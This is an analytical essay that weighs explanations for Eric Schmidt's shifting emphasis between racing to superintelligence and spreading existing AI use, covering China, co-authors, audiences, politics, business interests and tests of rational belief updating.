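Schmidt changed his priorities at least twice in 2025. In April he told Congress that the United States needed "to get there first", in August he and Xu put existing AI first, and in December he asked for both. Columnists noticed the August change, but a good explanation has to cover the other changes too.

August is also the hardest part to explain, because several possible causes came close together. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which left out AGI. The Shanghai conference ran from 26 to 28 July, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the op-ed appeared on 19 August. Only Schmidt, Xu and their editors know when work on the op-ed began, so the dates alone cannot identify the cause. A more useful test is what each possible cause would have changed in Schmidt's writing, and whether he had said the same things before it happened.

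| Explanation | When his emphasis should change | How it should change | What he wrote and said |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about AI capability | After DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and the advances of 2026 | Later dates for superintelligence after GPT-5, earlier ones in 2026 | About ten years away in both summer 2025 and November 2026 |
| Learning about China | After July 2025 | New claims about China's aims, same forecasts for AI | Both, and he said that China had surprised him |
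| Co-authors | With each new co-author | Superintelligence with Hendrycks and Wang, adoption with Xu, his own mixture alone | Fits his articles well, his interviews less well |
| Audience and outlet | From one audience to the next, even within a month | Similar messages to similar audiences | Fits March 2026, but two newspapers got different messages |
| Politics in Washington | After Trump took office in January 2025 | From reaching AGI first to exporting American AI | Still "get there first" in April 2025; worried about Chinese models abroad later |
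| Business interests | After he bought or founded a company | More about what the company sells | Asked for electricity before and after he co-founded an energy company |
| No change of belief | At no particular date | Both framings throughout, with steady forecasts | Mostly fits, except for his view of China |

### News about AI capability

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Xu said part of the surprise was how good the model was for its cost. She called the figures murky, but thought training had cost at least ten times less than at some American frontier labs. The news could support either racing for superintelligence or spreading AI use. If a Chinese lab could come so close for so little money, the race was tighter than Americans had thought. But a lead that a rival can copy cheaply is worth less, which makes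 it more important to use AI well.

Schmidt drew both conclusions at different times. Six weeks after R1 came out, he and his co-authors published a paper about the danger of one country monopolising superintelligence. By December, he was citing R1 in Time as a reminder that cheap, adaptable models may spread fastest. Schmidt said R1 changed his estimate of how far behind China was, but that cannot explain why he put one framing first in March and the other in August.

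GPT-5 looks like a better explanation for the shifts. Altman had said that its abilities scared him, and at the launch he called it a "PhD-level expert" in everyone's pocket. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece, accused him of selling investors a vision that was a very long way off. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes a mostly disappointed mood on X, where some people moved their AGI forecasts later.

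The disappointment with GPT-5 had more to do with expectations than with the model. Understanding AI judged it "solid". It reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the model "phenomenal", while Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *GPT-5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the launch had falsely suggested that progress had stalled. The post quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who thought leading models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

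Schmidt's doubts about AGI predated GPT-5. The op-ed's main evidence that AGI was uncertain was a survey from March, and by early summer he was already saying that models could not carry a pattern from one field to another. He still expected rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI scientists, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

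A month before he signed an op-ed saying that science had no clear path to superhuman intelligence, Schmidt was more optimistic about AI in at least one field than almost all the experts. GPT-5 may still have helped the op-ed succeed. An editor would have found the argument more timely in mid-August than in June, and readers were inclined to agree with it.

In 2026, however, there was evidence that AI was improving faster than expected. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he had predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

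Researchers also began to measure whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders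 cannot check much of this. It adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people who follow AI closely shortened their forecasts. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

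Schmidt's predicted dates for superintelligence barely moved, which suggests that news about AI capabilities didn't drive his change in emphasis. He had probably not read METR's report when he gave his Blackstone interview, since the two came out within days of each other. But the coding agents and the mathematics had already impressed him, and he still said that superintelligence might take ten years.

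Schmidt had also become more sceptical of Silicon Valley's timelines. In the summer of 2025 he suggested multiplying them by one and a half or two. That was about right, since Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen. By November 2026 Schmidt was turning Silicon Valley's two years into ten. The comparison is rough, because the earlier rule was for an explosion in capability and the later date was for superintelligence, but his growing scepticism is the opposite of what one would expect from someone following the news.

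### What he learned about China

The best evidence that China changed Schmidt's emphasis is his own explanation. In September 2025 he said the Chinese were doing "something more different than I thought". Earlier that year he had conceded that DeepSeek proved him wrong about a two-year gap. In May 2026 he revised the gap again, to under six months, which IT之家 reports he compared to "nanoseconds" in his industry. He has not made a comparable admission about AI itself, and his forecast for superintelligence has stayed roughly the same, so his shift probably came from a changed view of China.

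Xu said one of the things that struck her most on the Shanghai visit was how pervasive the robots were, and seven months later she and Schmidt published an essay about Chinese robots. She also had a reason to think China's interest in robots would last. The country's workforce is shrinking, and she said government and companies were in a "frenzy" about robots largely because they needed machines to fill the gap.

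The Shanghai trade fair could have given Schmidt and Xu a lopsided picture of Chinese AI, because companies go there to show products. Visitors see robots and smart glasses, but are unlikely to see anyone training a frontier model. CSET's researchers thought the pair had misread China in this way. Schmidt also had more than applications in mind when he went, since Tang reports that he used his appearance there to ask whether AI should be allowed to replicate itself.

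His interest in adoption also long predated the Shanghai visit. He had been urging the Pentagon to use existing AI since 2017, and at least a month before the visit he called using more AI at work a national emergency. The visit may still have persuaded him that China was acting on the idea.

To conclude that Silicon Valley should worry less about AGI, Schmidt also had to believe that China's approach would give China more power. Without that belief, an American who thought China was not racing to AGI could conclude that the United States has time to build it carefully. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman recommend roughly that for a world in which superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is not racing. Schmidt could have got his belief about China's approach from Shanghai, from Xu or from his own earlier work on military adoption.

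More recent news from China will help test this explanation. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. If Schmidt's emphasis depends on what he thinks China wants, he should soon write more about a race to superintelligence. But faster progress at American labs would push him the same way, so it would be hard to tell which caused the change.

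### Co-authors and audiences

Schmidt seems to have reversed himself partly because readers treated joint texts as his alone. He is the only person who worked on both the March and August texts, which had three other writers between them. Hendrycks was the lead author of the March paper, but Nolan's (2025) headline, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, names only Schmidt. Someone who followed the headlines would have seen him sound the alarm about superintelligence in March and tell people to stop obsessing over it in August.

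Schmidt published two essays in Time three months apart. Only the one he wrote alone, in December 2025, mentions AGI. Part of the difference must come from the subject, because the essay he co-wrote in March 2026 was about robots and had less reason to mention AGI. But later that month, speaking alone to technologists, he endorsed the race again and did not object to the American focus on AGI.

Xu's influence is harder to judge because she leads work on China and AI policy in Schmidt's office. She may have persuaded him, or he may equally have already wanted to make an argument about Chinese adoption and turned to the person on his staff who knew most about it. In that case, his change of emphasis led him to choose her as co-author. The same uncertainty applies to Hendrycks and Wang, since someone who signs a paper on deterring superintelligence projects presumably already takes superintelligence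 seriously.

His solo remarks are also a reason to credit less of the op-ed to Xu. He repeated its view of China without her in September. According to The Singju Post, he said in March 2026 that people easily convince themselves that fully human-like agents are a year or two away, but "We don't have the science for that yet." This closely matches the op-ed's claim that science has no clear path. He has not repeated on his own the complaint that Silicon Valley focuses too much on AGI, so that is the part Xu most plausibly influenced.

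The audience could explain some of the same differences. In March 2026, Schmidt talked about dancing robots to the general readers of Time and about a race to technologists. That October, he appeared on the podcast of Norway's wealth fund, whose host invests in thousands of companies and would naturally want to hear about all the topics he covered. Schmidt talked about cutting layers of management. InternetUA reports that he also described the birth of a non-human mind and warned that companies and states that failed to adapt would be left behind. He denied that AI was a financial bubble, arguing that Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's had at its record pace.

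His choice of audience explains less well what he claims to be true. The Washington Post and the New York Times have similar readers, but he urged investment in huge data centres in the Post in January 2025 and criticised spending on them in the Times that August. In September, he gave the technology investors who host the All-In podcast much the same account of China as he had given the Times's readers. His audience seems more likely to affect what he leaves out. For instance, he did not mention MAIM to Congress, where a theory about why China might sabotage American data centres would have complicated his request for more of them.

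### Politics in Washington

Schmidt has taken part in Washington's debate about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that technology companies spread the idea of a race because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

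According to the article, officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would stay dominant. It lists Schmidt, his Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET and the think tank RAND among the people and organisations that "appear to have shaped" this thinking. Some officials also came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. One of them, Jason Matheny, was among several officials behind the 2022 controls on chip exports.

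The evidence on Schmidt is thin. The article shows that he was well connected and that the commission's report was influential, but it cites no meeting or memo in which he persuaded anyone to race to AGI, and the report hardly mentioned AGI. He first made something close to the full argument for such a race in November 2024, when the Biden administration was about to leave office. It is much safer to say that he helped persuade Washington that AI was a contest with China. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and others, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already argued that China was not racing, so it is not an independent check on that view. It discloses that its publisher's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND.

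After Trump took office, the White House still spoke of a "race" but changed the goal of that race. Transformer reports that White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". In this view, the United States wins by exporting its chips, models and standards, and tight controls on chip sales could hinder that effort.

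Schmidt told Congress that America must reach superhuman AI first nearly three months after the inauguration, which makes it less likely that he changed his position to suit the new administration. His op-ed with Xu also doesn't closely match the White House's position. Schmidt and Xu wanted Americans to use AI in hospitals and schools, while Sacks and Krishnan mainly wanted foreigners to use American AI. Schmidt moved closer to them later, when he began to warn that most of the world would run on Chinese models. But DeepSeek had already given him a reason to worry about that in early 2025, so he could have reached this view without the White House's influence.

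Politics helps explain what stayed the same. "There's an open secret in DC," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Since 2017 Schmidt has cited China when asking for research money, immigration, chip factories, electricity, open models and robots. The word "race" also stayed in use after the op-ed. On 24 September 2025 Schmidt explained on All-In that China was doing something different. The next day, *‘Don’t screw it up’* (Buntz, 2025) opened with a line about a global technology race that the United States could still win, then reported his warning about American innovation.

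### Business interests

Schmidt bought a controlling interest in the rocket maker Relativity Space in March 2025 and became its chief executive. Months later he co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build power plants and data centres in West Texas, starting with natural gas (Blum, 2026, *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger*). The rocket business has no obvious connection with either racing for superintelligence or spreading AI use. Bolt would profit from both, since data centres can sell computing power to labs training frontier models or to hospitals running older ones.

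He was already asking for more electricity for AI in a December 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, before Bolt existed. And a data-centre developer gains nothing from a New York Times op-ed that criticises the industry for building "at all cost".

His business interests may have affected his wording. Explaining Bolt to Blum, he said that AI's biggest bottleneck was "not algorithms, but energy". About two months earlier, he had probably told the Moonshots podcast that superintelligence would need another algorithmic breakthrough. Both statements could be true, since energy might limit today's AI and algorithms future AI, but as chairman of an energy company he had an obvious reason to emphasise energy. He says he keeps working because Henry Kissinger taught him that periods of great change demand responsibility and action. That is a reason to be involved in AI, but it could lead him to either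 framing.

### One view with several parts

Finally, Schmidt may have believed much the same thing throughout and written about different parts of it. On this account, he thinks superintelligence is coming within about a decade, existing AI is already very valuable, and China is a serious competitor in both. The March 2025 paper already called adoption a determining factor in national strength, and the August op-ed ends by accepting that the frontier will advance. His ten-year estimate hardly changed between the two or afterwards.

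Almost any mixture of statements would fit such a broad view, so it can be tested only on specific claims, such as whether his forecasts stayed steady. It does well on forecasts but fails on China, where he said he had changed his mind. It also explains priorities less well. A person can believe both that AGI matters and that hospitals need AI, but "get there first" and a warning against fixation on AGI imply different choices for a company deciding where to spend its next billion dollars.

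### How the explanations rank

The explanation that fits best is that Schmidt's view of China changed while his expectations for AI stayed roughly the same. This accounts for the timing of the August op-ed, fits the reason he gave, and explains why his account of China outlasted his criticism of AGI. The influence of his co-authors ranks second because it best explains that criticism. Audience ranks third because it accounts for differences within a single month but explains less well why he told similar readers different things.

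News about AI capability ranks fourth among the drivers of Schmidt's shift. It affected his estimates of China and probably helped the op-ed get attention, but his forecast for superintelligence did not track it. Politics explains why he kept using China as an argument, but very little of the change in August. Business interests rank last because they do not clearly favour either framing.

The order of the first two is less certain than it looks. Xu went to Shanghai with Schmidt, works for him on China and wrote the op-ed with him. Public evidence cannot separate the influence of what he saw there from that of what she told him about it. The effects of co-author and audience are nearly as hard to separate, because he rarely writes for the same readers both alone and with someone else. A draft of the op-ed from before 26 July would be more informative than any further interview, because it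 would rule out both the Shanghai visit and GPT-5 as the op-ed's origin.

### The other strategists

The same ranking does not apply to everyone. The retired general Jack Shanahan published an op-ed that CSET treated as making the same main point as Schmidt's. Shanahan did not write it with Xu, so Schmidt's choice of co-author cannot fully explain the shift. The argument was evidently circulating among people who work on defence and technology, as the CNAS commentary of 30 July also suggests.

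News about AI capabilities explains Sacks's shift better than Schmidt's. Sacks published his post arguing against a fast takeoff two days after GPT-5 came out, and his evidence was that the leading models were scoring about the same. But he also worked for a White House that had just left AGI out of its plan, and the post defended that choice. Only a statement from before he took the job could show whether his argument came before the policy.

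Ben Buchanan said in late 2025 that he saw no slowdown in AI, which rules out disappointment with the technology as the reason for his growing interest in adoption. He had left the government in January 2025. His next piece, written with Tantum Collins, is about a bargain between government and industry, and the one after that, written with Dean Ball, is about the risks of frontier AI. The explanation that a change of co-author drove the shift therefore fits him fairly well.

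Business interests deserve more weight in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. Transformer calls the race framing "a lucrative investment thesis" for him, because his fund mainly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres. His holdings give him a reason to keep that framing now, but they are much weaker evidence of why he adopted it, since he published his essays shortly before he launched the fund.

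Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took recursive self-improvement more seriously in November 2026, as one would expect after a year in which AI had begun to speed up AI research. Schmidt saw the same progress but kept roughly the same forecast date for superintelligence.

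## What the shifts show about conviction

A strategist who stops writing about a race to superintelligence and starts writing about AI in hospitals and factories may no longer expect superintelligence, but the change of subject is weak evidence of that. Strategists have separate views on how likely superintelligence is in the near future and how much would depend on it. Their advice is a third matter, because it concerns what the country should do with its next billion dollars, given what everyone else is already doing.

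People who disagree about the probability of an imminent intelligence explosion can still give similar advice. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year, while Erdil expected full automation around 2040. Yet both thought the world needed a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence might require a global treaty.

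### The same belief, different advice

Suppose a strategist sees a 30% chance that superintelligence comes soon and gives a decisive advantage to the first country that builds it. In the other 70% of cases, power depends on how well a country uses ordinary AI. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| | Reaching superintelligence first | Using ordinary AI well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this decides national power | 30% | 70% |
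| Value of success in that case | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Expected stake | 300 units | 70 units |
| Added chance of success from another $10 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Expected gain from the $10 billion | 0.3 units | 1.4 units |

More than four times as much is at stake in superintelligence as in adoption, so the strategist can honestly call superintelligence the most important issue in AI. But the example assumes that companies already spend so much on the frontier that another $10 billion would make little difference, and that far less money goes into helping ordinary organisations use AI. The strategist should therefore recommend spending the $10 billion on adoption.

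If the frontier were short of money, so that $10 billion added two percentage points there too, the gain would be 6 units. The strategist should then recommend the frontier, even though their estimate of the probability is still 30%. With the original table's figures, doubling the probability to 60% would not change the advice, because the frontier would gain 0.6 units and adoption 0.8. The advice changes only when the probability passes two-thirds. A reader who inferred the strategist's belief from the advice would be wrong in both cases.

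The assumption about money is realistic. Schmidt estimated in March 2026 that a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion, according to The Singju Post. A hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, which he thought American investors could raise over five years. Some of those investors are already betting on recursive self-improvement. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, as Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. A strategist who agrees with these investors has less reason to call for more such investment.

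This could reconcile much of what Schmidt said in 2025. In April he asked Congress for electricity, which the labs could not buy quickly at any price. In August he and Selina Xu asked companies to do more with existing models, work they thought Silicon Valley was neglecting. Someone whose belief had not changed could make both requests, because each was for something in short supply.

It does not cover everything in the op-ed, though. Schmidt and Xu also wrote that science had no clear path to superhuman intelligence, which is a claim about how likely superintelligence is. If Schmidt still expected superintelligence within ten years, as he had said that summer, he could have said so and still called for wider adoption.

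The blogger Scott Alexander keeps these questions apart in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the most brilliant people in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than one year, a 50% chance that it will be less than four and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten. He thinks human-level AI will probably take longer than this to spread, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive before the spread is complete. Schmidt expected the same order in the summer of 2025, and on that view it makes sense to write about both superintelligence and the spread of AI.

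### A test for beliefs that move too much

Suppose that the change of framing does reflect a change of belief, and that a strategist gives superintelligence, say, a 60% chance in spring, 20% in August and 60% again in December. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) devised a way to judge such a record without knowing what evidence the person saw. Their paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, starts from the idea that when people change their minds rationally, they should on average become more certain.

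Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero when someone is sure either way. If someone updates rationally, their expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in an earlier draft, illustrate this with someone watching two fair coins land one after the other. At first the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half the time the first coin lands tails, and the probability falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

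The rule works because a rational person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. Anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. For one step from p to a new probability q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). Since q equals p on average, this difference averages zero for each step, and so for any number of steps.

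The invented strategist moves by 0.4 twice. The square of 0.4 is 0.16, so the total movement is 0.32. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, in both spring and December, so the strategist has changed their mind twice without becoming more certain.

This suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the rule is about averages and a rational person can get misleading evidence. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, someone starts at 50% and receives two signals, each of which is right three-quarters of the time. In three cases out of eight, the signals contradict each other, and the person moves away from 50% and then back to it.

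A hypothetical strategist's confidence in a view might fall from 60% to 20% and then return to 60%. A rational person at 60% can drop to 20% at most half the time, because the rises in the other cases have to balance the drops. Someone at 20% can climb to 60% at most a third of the time, so a rational person could make both shifts at most one time in six. But among nine strategists, a reader could easily find one who had made both, and people are more likely to write about that strategist than about the other eight.

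Augenblick and Rabin would need far more movement to reject rationality based on one person's path of beliefs. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, their simplest proof sets the limit at a total movement of 5. A better proof lowers it to 2.69, and they think the true figure is about 1.31. The invented strategist, who starts close to 50%, would have to make the round trip five times to exceed even 1.31.

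The test works better when it combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than rational updating would produce. Some excess is therefore normal even among people who forecast regularly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

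Schmidt's record could fit that pattern. He changed his account of China in the months after a few days at a Shanghai trade fair, though so short a visit is weak evidence of China's aims. He kept roughly the same date for superintelligence after AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, though those solutions are strong evidence of what AI can do. But he had predicted the mathematical breakthroughs in 2025, so they should not have changed his mind much.

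Nobody can run the test on Schmidt, because he gives dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call any sequence of expected values too erratic to be rational unless we know the range of outcomes the person considers possible. An expected date that moves from 2030 to 2036 and back would be strange for someone who was sure superintelligence would come in the early 2030s, but unremarkable for someone who thought it could come at any time between next year and 2100.

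A reader could try to guess the probabilities from an author's prose, but errors in the guesses would look like changes of mind. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that random error adds twice its variance to the movement at each step, which can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose a strategist's belief stayed at 40%, but a reader's guesses were typically off by 20 percentage points. Over two steps, the errors alone would add 0.16 on average, half the movement in the invented example.

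### Forecasts that belong to San Francisco

Schmidt attributes his best-known forecast to other people. The forum post *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes a Harvard talk, from May 2024 or earlier, in which he said "I'll parrot Sam's speech at OpenAI" before predicting AGI within a few years. By April 2025 he was calling such views the San Francisco consensus.

Schmidt, who no longer runs an AI company, can usefully tell audiences what people at the leading labs expect, since they see models before the public does. But he also risks little by attributing the forecast to them. He can take credit for passing it on if it comes true, and say it was theirs if it fails. Listeners may still take the forecast as his own, and the Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) calls the San Francisco consensus "his theory".

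He takes more responsibility for the forecast when he adds his own estimate to it. In the July 2025 interview, he said the consensus dates were probably off by a factor of one and a half to two, "which is pretty close" (The Singju Post, 2025). Readers can work out his own dates from that and check them later. He was even clearer at Harvard that December. The Sociable's *'I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit'* (2025) quotes him as saying that people in San Francisco expected recursive self-improvement in two years and that "I double that to four years". But he also said "We believe that this is going to happen soon", so it was unclear whether he counted himself among the believers.

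In March 2026 he gave no multiplier. He used phrases such as "in this argument" to present San Francisco's reasoning as other people's, and said the science for fully human-like agents did not exist yet. This is consistent with what he said in July, since scientists could still make the missing discovery within four years. But unlike the July statement, which can be checked by a set date, the March one describes only the present and makes no prediction about 2029.

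| When | What he said San Francisco expected | His own estimate | Whether AI was improving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | An explosion in capability by 2026 or 2027 | One and a half to two times as long | "Already crossed", within limited functions |
| December 2025 | Self-improvement in two years | Four years | "Not true today" |
| March 2026 | Superintelligence in two to three years | No date | "Not happening yet" |
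| Early November 2026 | Superintelligence in two years | Perhaps ten years | Yes, in the loose sense of systems that test and improve their own code |
| Late November 2026 | Not mentioned | No date | "Occurring now, this month" |

The last row comes from a weak source. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) repeats lines from a video clip that someone posted on X on 29 November. Schmidt says in the clip that self-improvement is raising AI's intelligence so fast that "I can't keep up with it". The quotation breaks off mid-sentence, and the post doesn't include the question he was answering or the date he spoke.

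The last column goes from yes to no and back to yes, but Schmidt was using the term in different ways. In July 2025 he meant that systems were learning from their own reasoning on some tasks. In December he meant systems learning without anyone telling them to. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which AI must repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. In August 2026 Axios reported that the industry had not met it, partly because people still chose the research goals.

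Changing definitions probably don't explain all of it. "Shocking" is a strong word for something Schmidt had described as absent in March, and METR had published its evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic earlier in November. If the clip is representative, news about AI moved him more than his steady dates for superintelligence suggest. Self-improvement, which he had forecast within four years, would also have arrived in about one. He has not explained how that fits with waiting perhaps ten years for superintelligence.

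### Opportunism or hedging

A harsher reading is that Schmidt says whatever suits him at the time. The Sociable bases its case on his story about Henry Kissinger, who had asked Schmidt whether people would take up arms against AI or turn it into a new religion. Schmidt said he hoped for the religion, "because of course I benefit from the new religion, I guess". This reads more like a joke at his own expense than the confession The Sociable takes it to be, and someone hiding a motive would be unlikely to reveal it at Harvard.

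He was just as open in March 2026, when he told Peter Diamandis that he favoured putting data centres in space because he part-owned a rocket company. That opinion seems to follow his interests, though he let the audience discount it by disclosing them. His forecasts for superintelligence have no similar link to his investments.

A better argument for the charge is that Schmidt has asked for the same things, electricity and skilled immigrants, both when he stressed the race and when he stressed adoption. A reader can fairly suspect that he picks his reasons to suit the audience. But an honest person who was unsure about superintelligence would also favour measures that help either way, as Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman advise governments to do. To tell opportunism from honest uncertainty, one would need to see Schmidt ask for something that cost him money or made sense under only one framing.

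Schmidt's defenders can also point out that many people changed their forecasts in 2025. Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made short timelines popular early in the year, but that by the second half forecasts were longer than before those models appeared. The August op-ed fits that swing. Wiblin also asks whether the swing came from research results or just from mood, so the wider shift does not prove that Schmidt had good reasons for his.

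Hedging is appropriate under uncertainty, but it should be visible in the text. The December 2025 essay in Time hedges openly, describing several contests and advising the United States to compete in all of them. The April testimony ("we must win") and the August op-ed mostly do not hedge. Each presents its own priority confidently, and a reader has to compare them to see that Schmidt was unsure. Schmidt can therefore be criticized for often writing with more certainty than his record as a whole supports, which is a milder charge than opportunism.

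### What would count as evidence

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed more often than Schmidt's, but they are much easier to judge because he and his colleagues publish the history. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median date for AGI, the date by which he thinks it has a 50% chance of existing. It was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. During 2025 it moved to 2028 and then to about 2030. In early 2026 he moved his median for AI that can fully replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced the change with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August the group's timelines were slightly shorter again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

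Although the group published its numbers, several newspapers exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing the year it had once thought most likely with a later median. Because the group had kept dated records, it could show exactly where the mistake was.

Kokotajlo also explained why he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He credited a benchmark-based argument by two other forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. He added that he had probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions, an admission that an author who wanted only to look consistent would have left out.

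Schmidt has been fairly open and consistent about his reasons. He admitted his mistake about how far China lagged, and since the summer of 2025 he has given different audiences the same technical reason for doubting the shortest timelines. This consistency is the best sign that his doubts are sincere, since someone inventing doubts to suit the occasion would be less likely to keep repeating the same one.

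Choices can also show conviction, but only those that would turn out badly if the belief were wrong. In February 2024 Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%. A commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Schmidt's energy and data-centre company is a much larger commitment but weaker evidence of conviction, since it could profit from either a race for superintelligence or wider AI use. According to Sekhon, the AI industry's spending will pay off only if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes that spending better evidence of what investors believe.

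Asking strategists the same question at regular intervals would remove the problem with definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a panel's new answers to a question first put to it in the summer of 2025. If well-known strategists joined such a panel, a researcher could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to them as a group after a few years.

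Finally, an author can explain how a new text fits with older ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and noted that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could simply take over all white-collar work. Schmidt has given a similar explanation of his views on China, but he has not publicly explained how "get there first" fits with an op-ed against obsessing over AGI.
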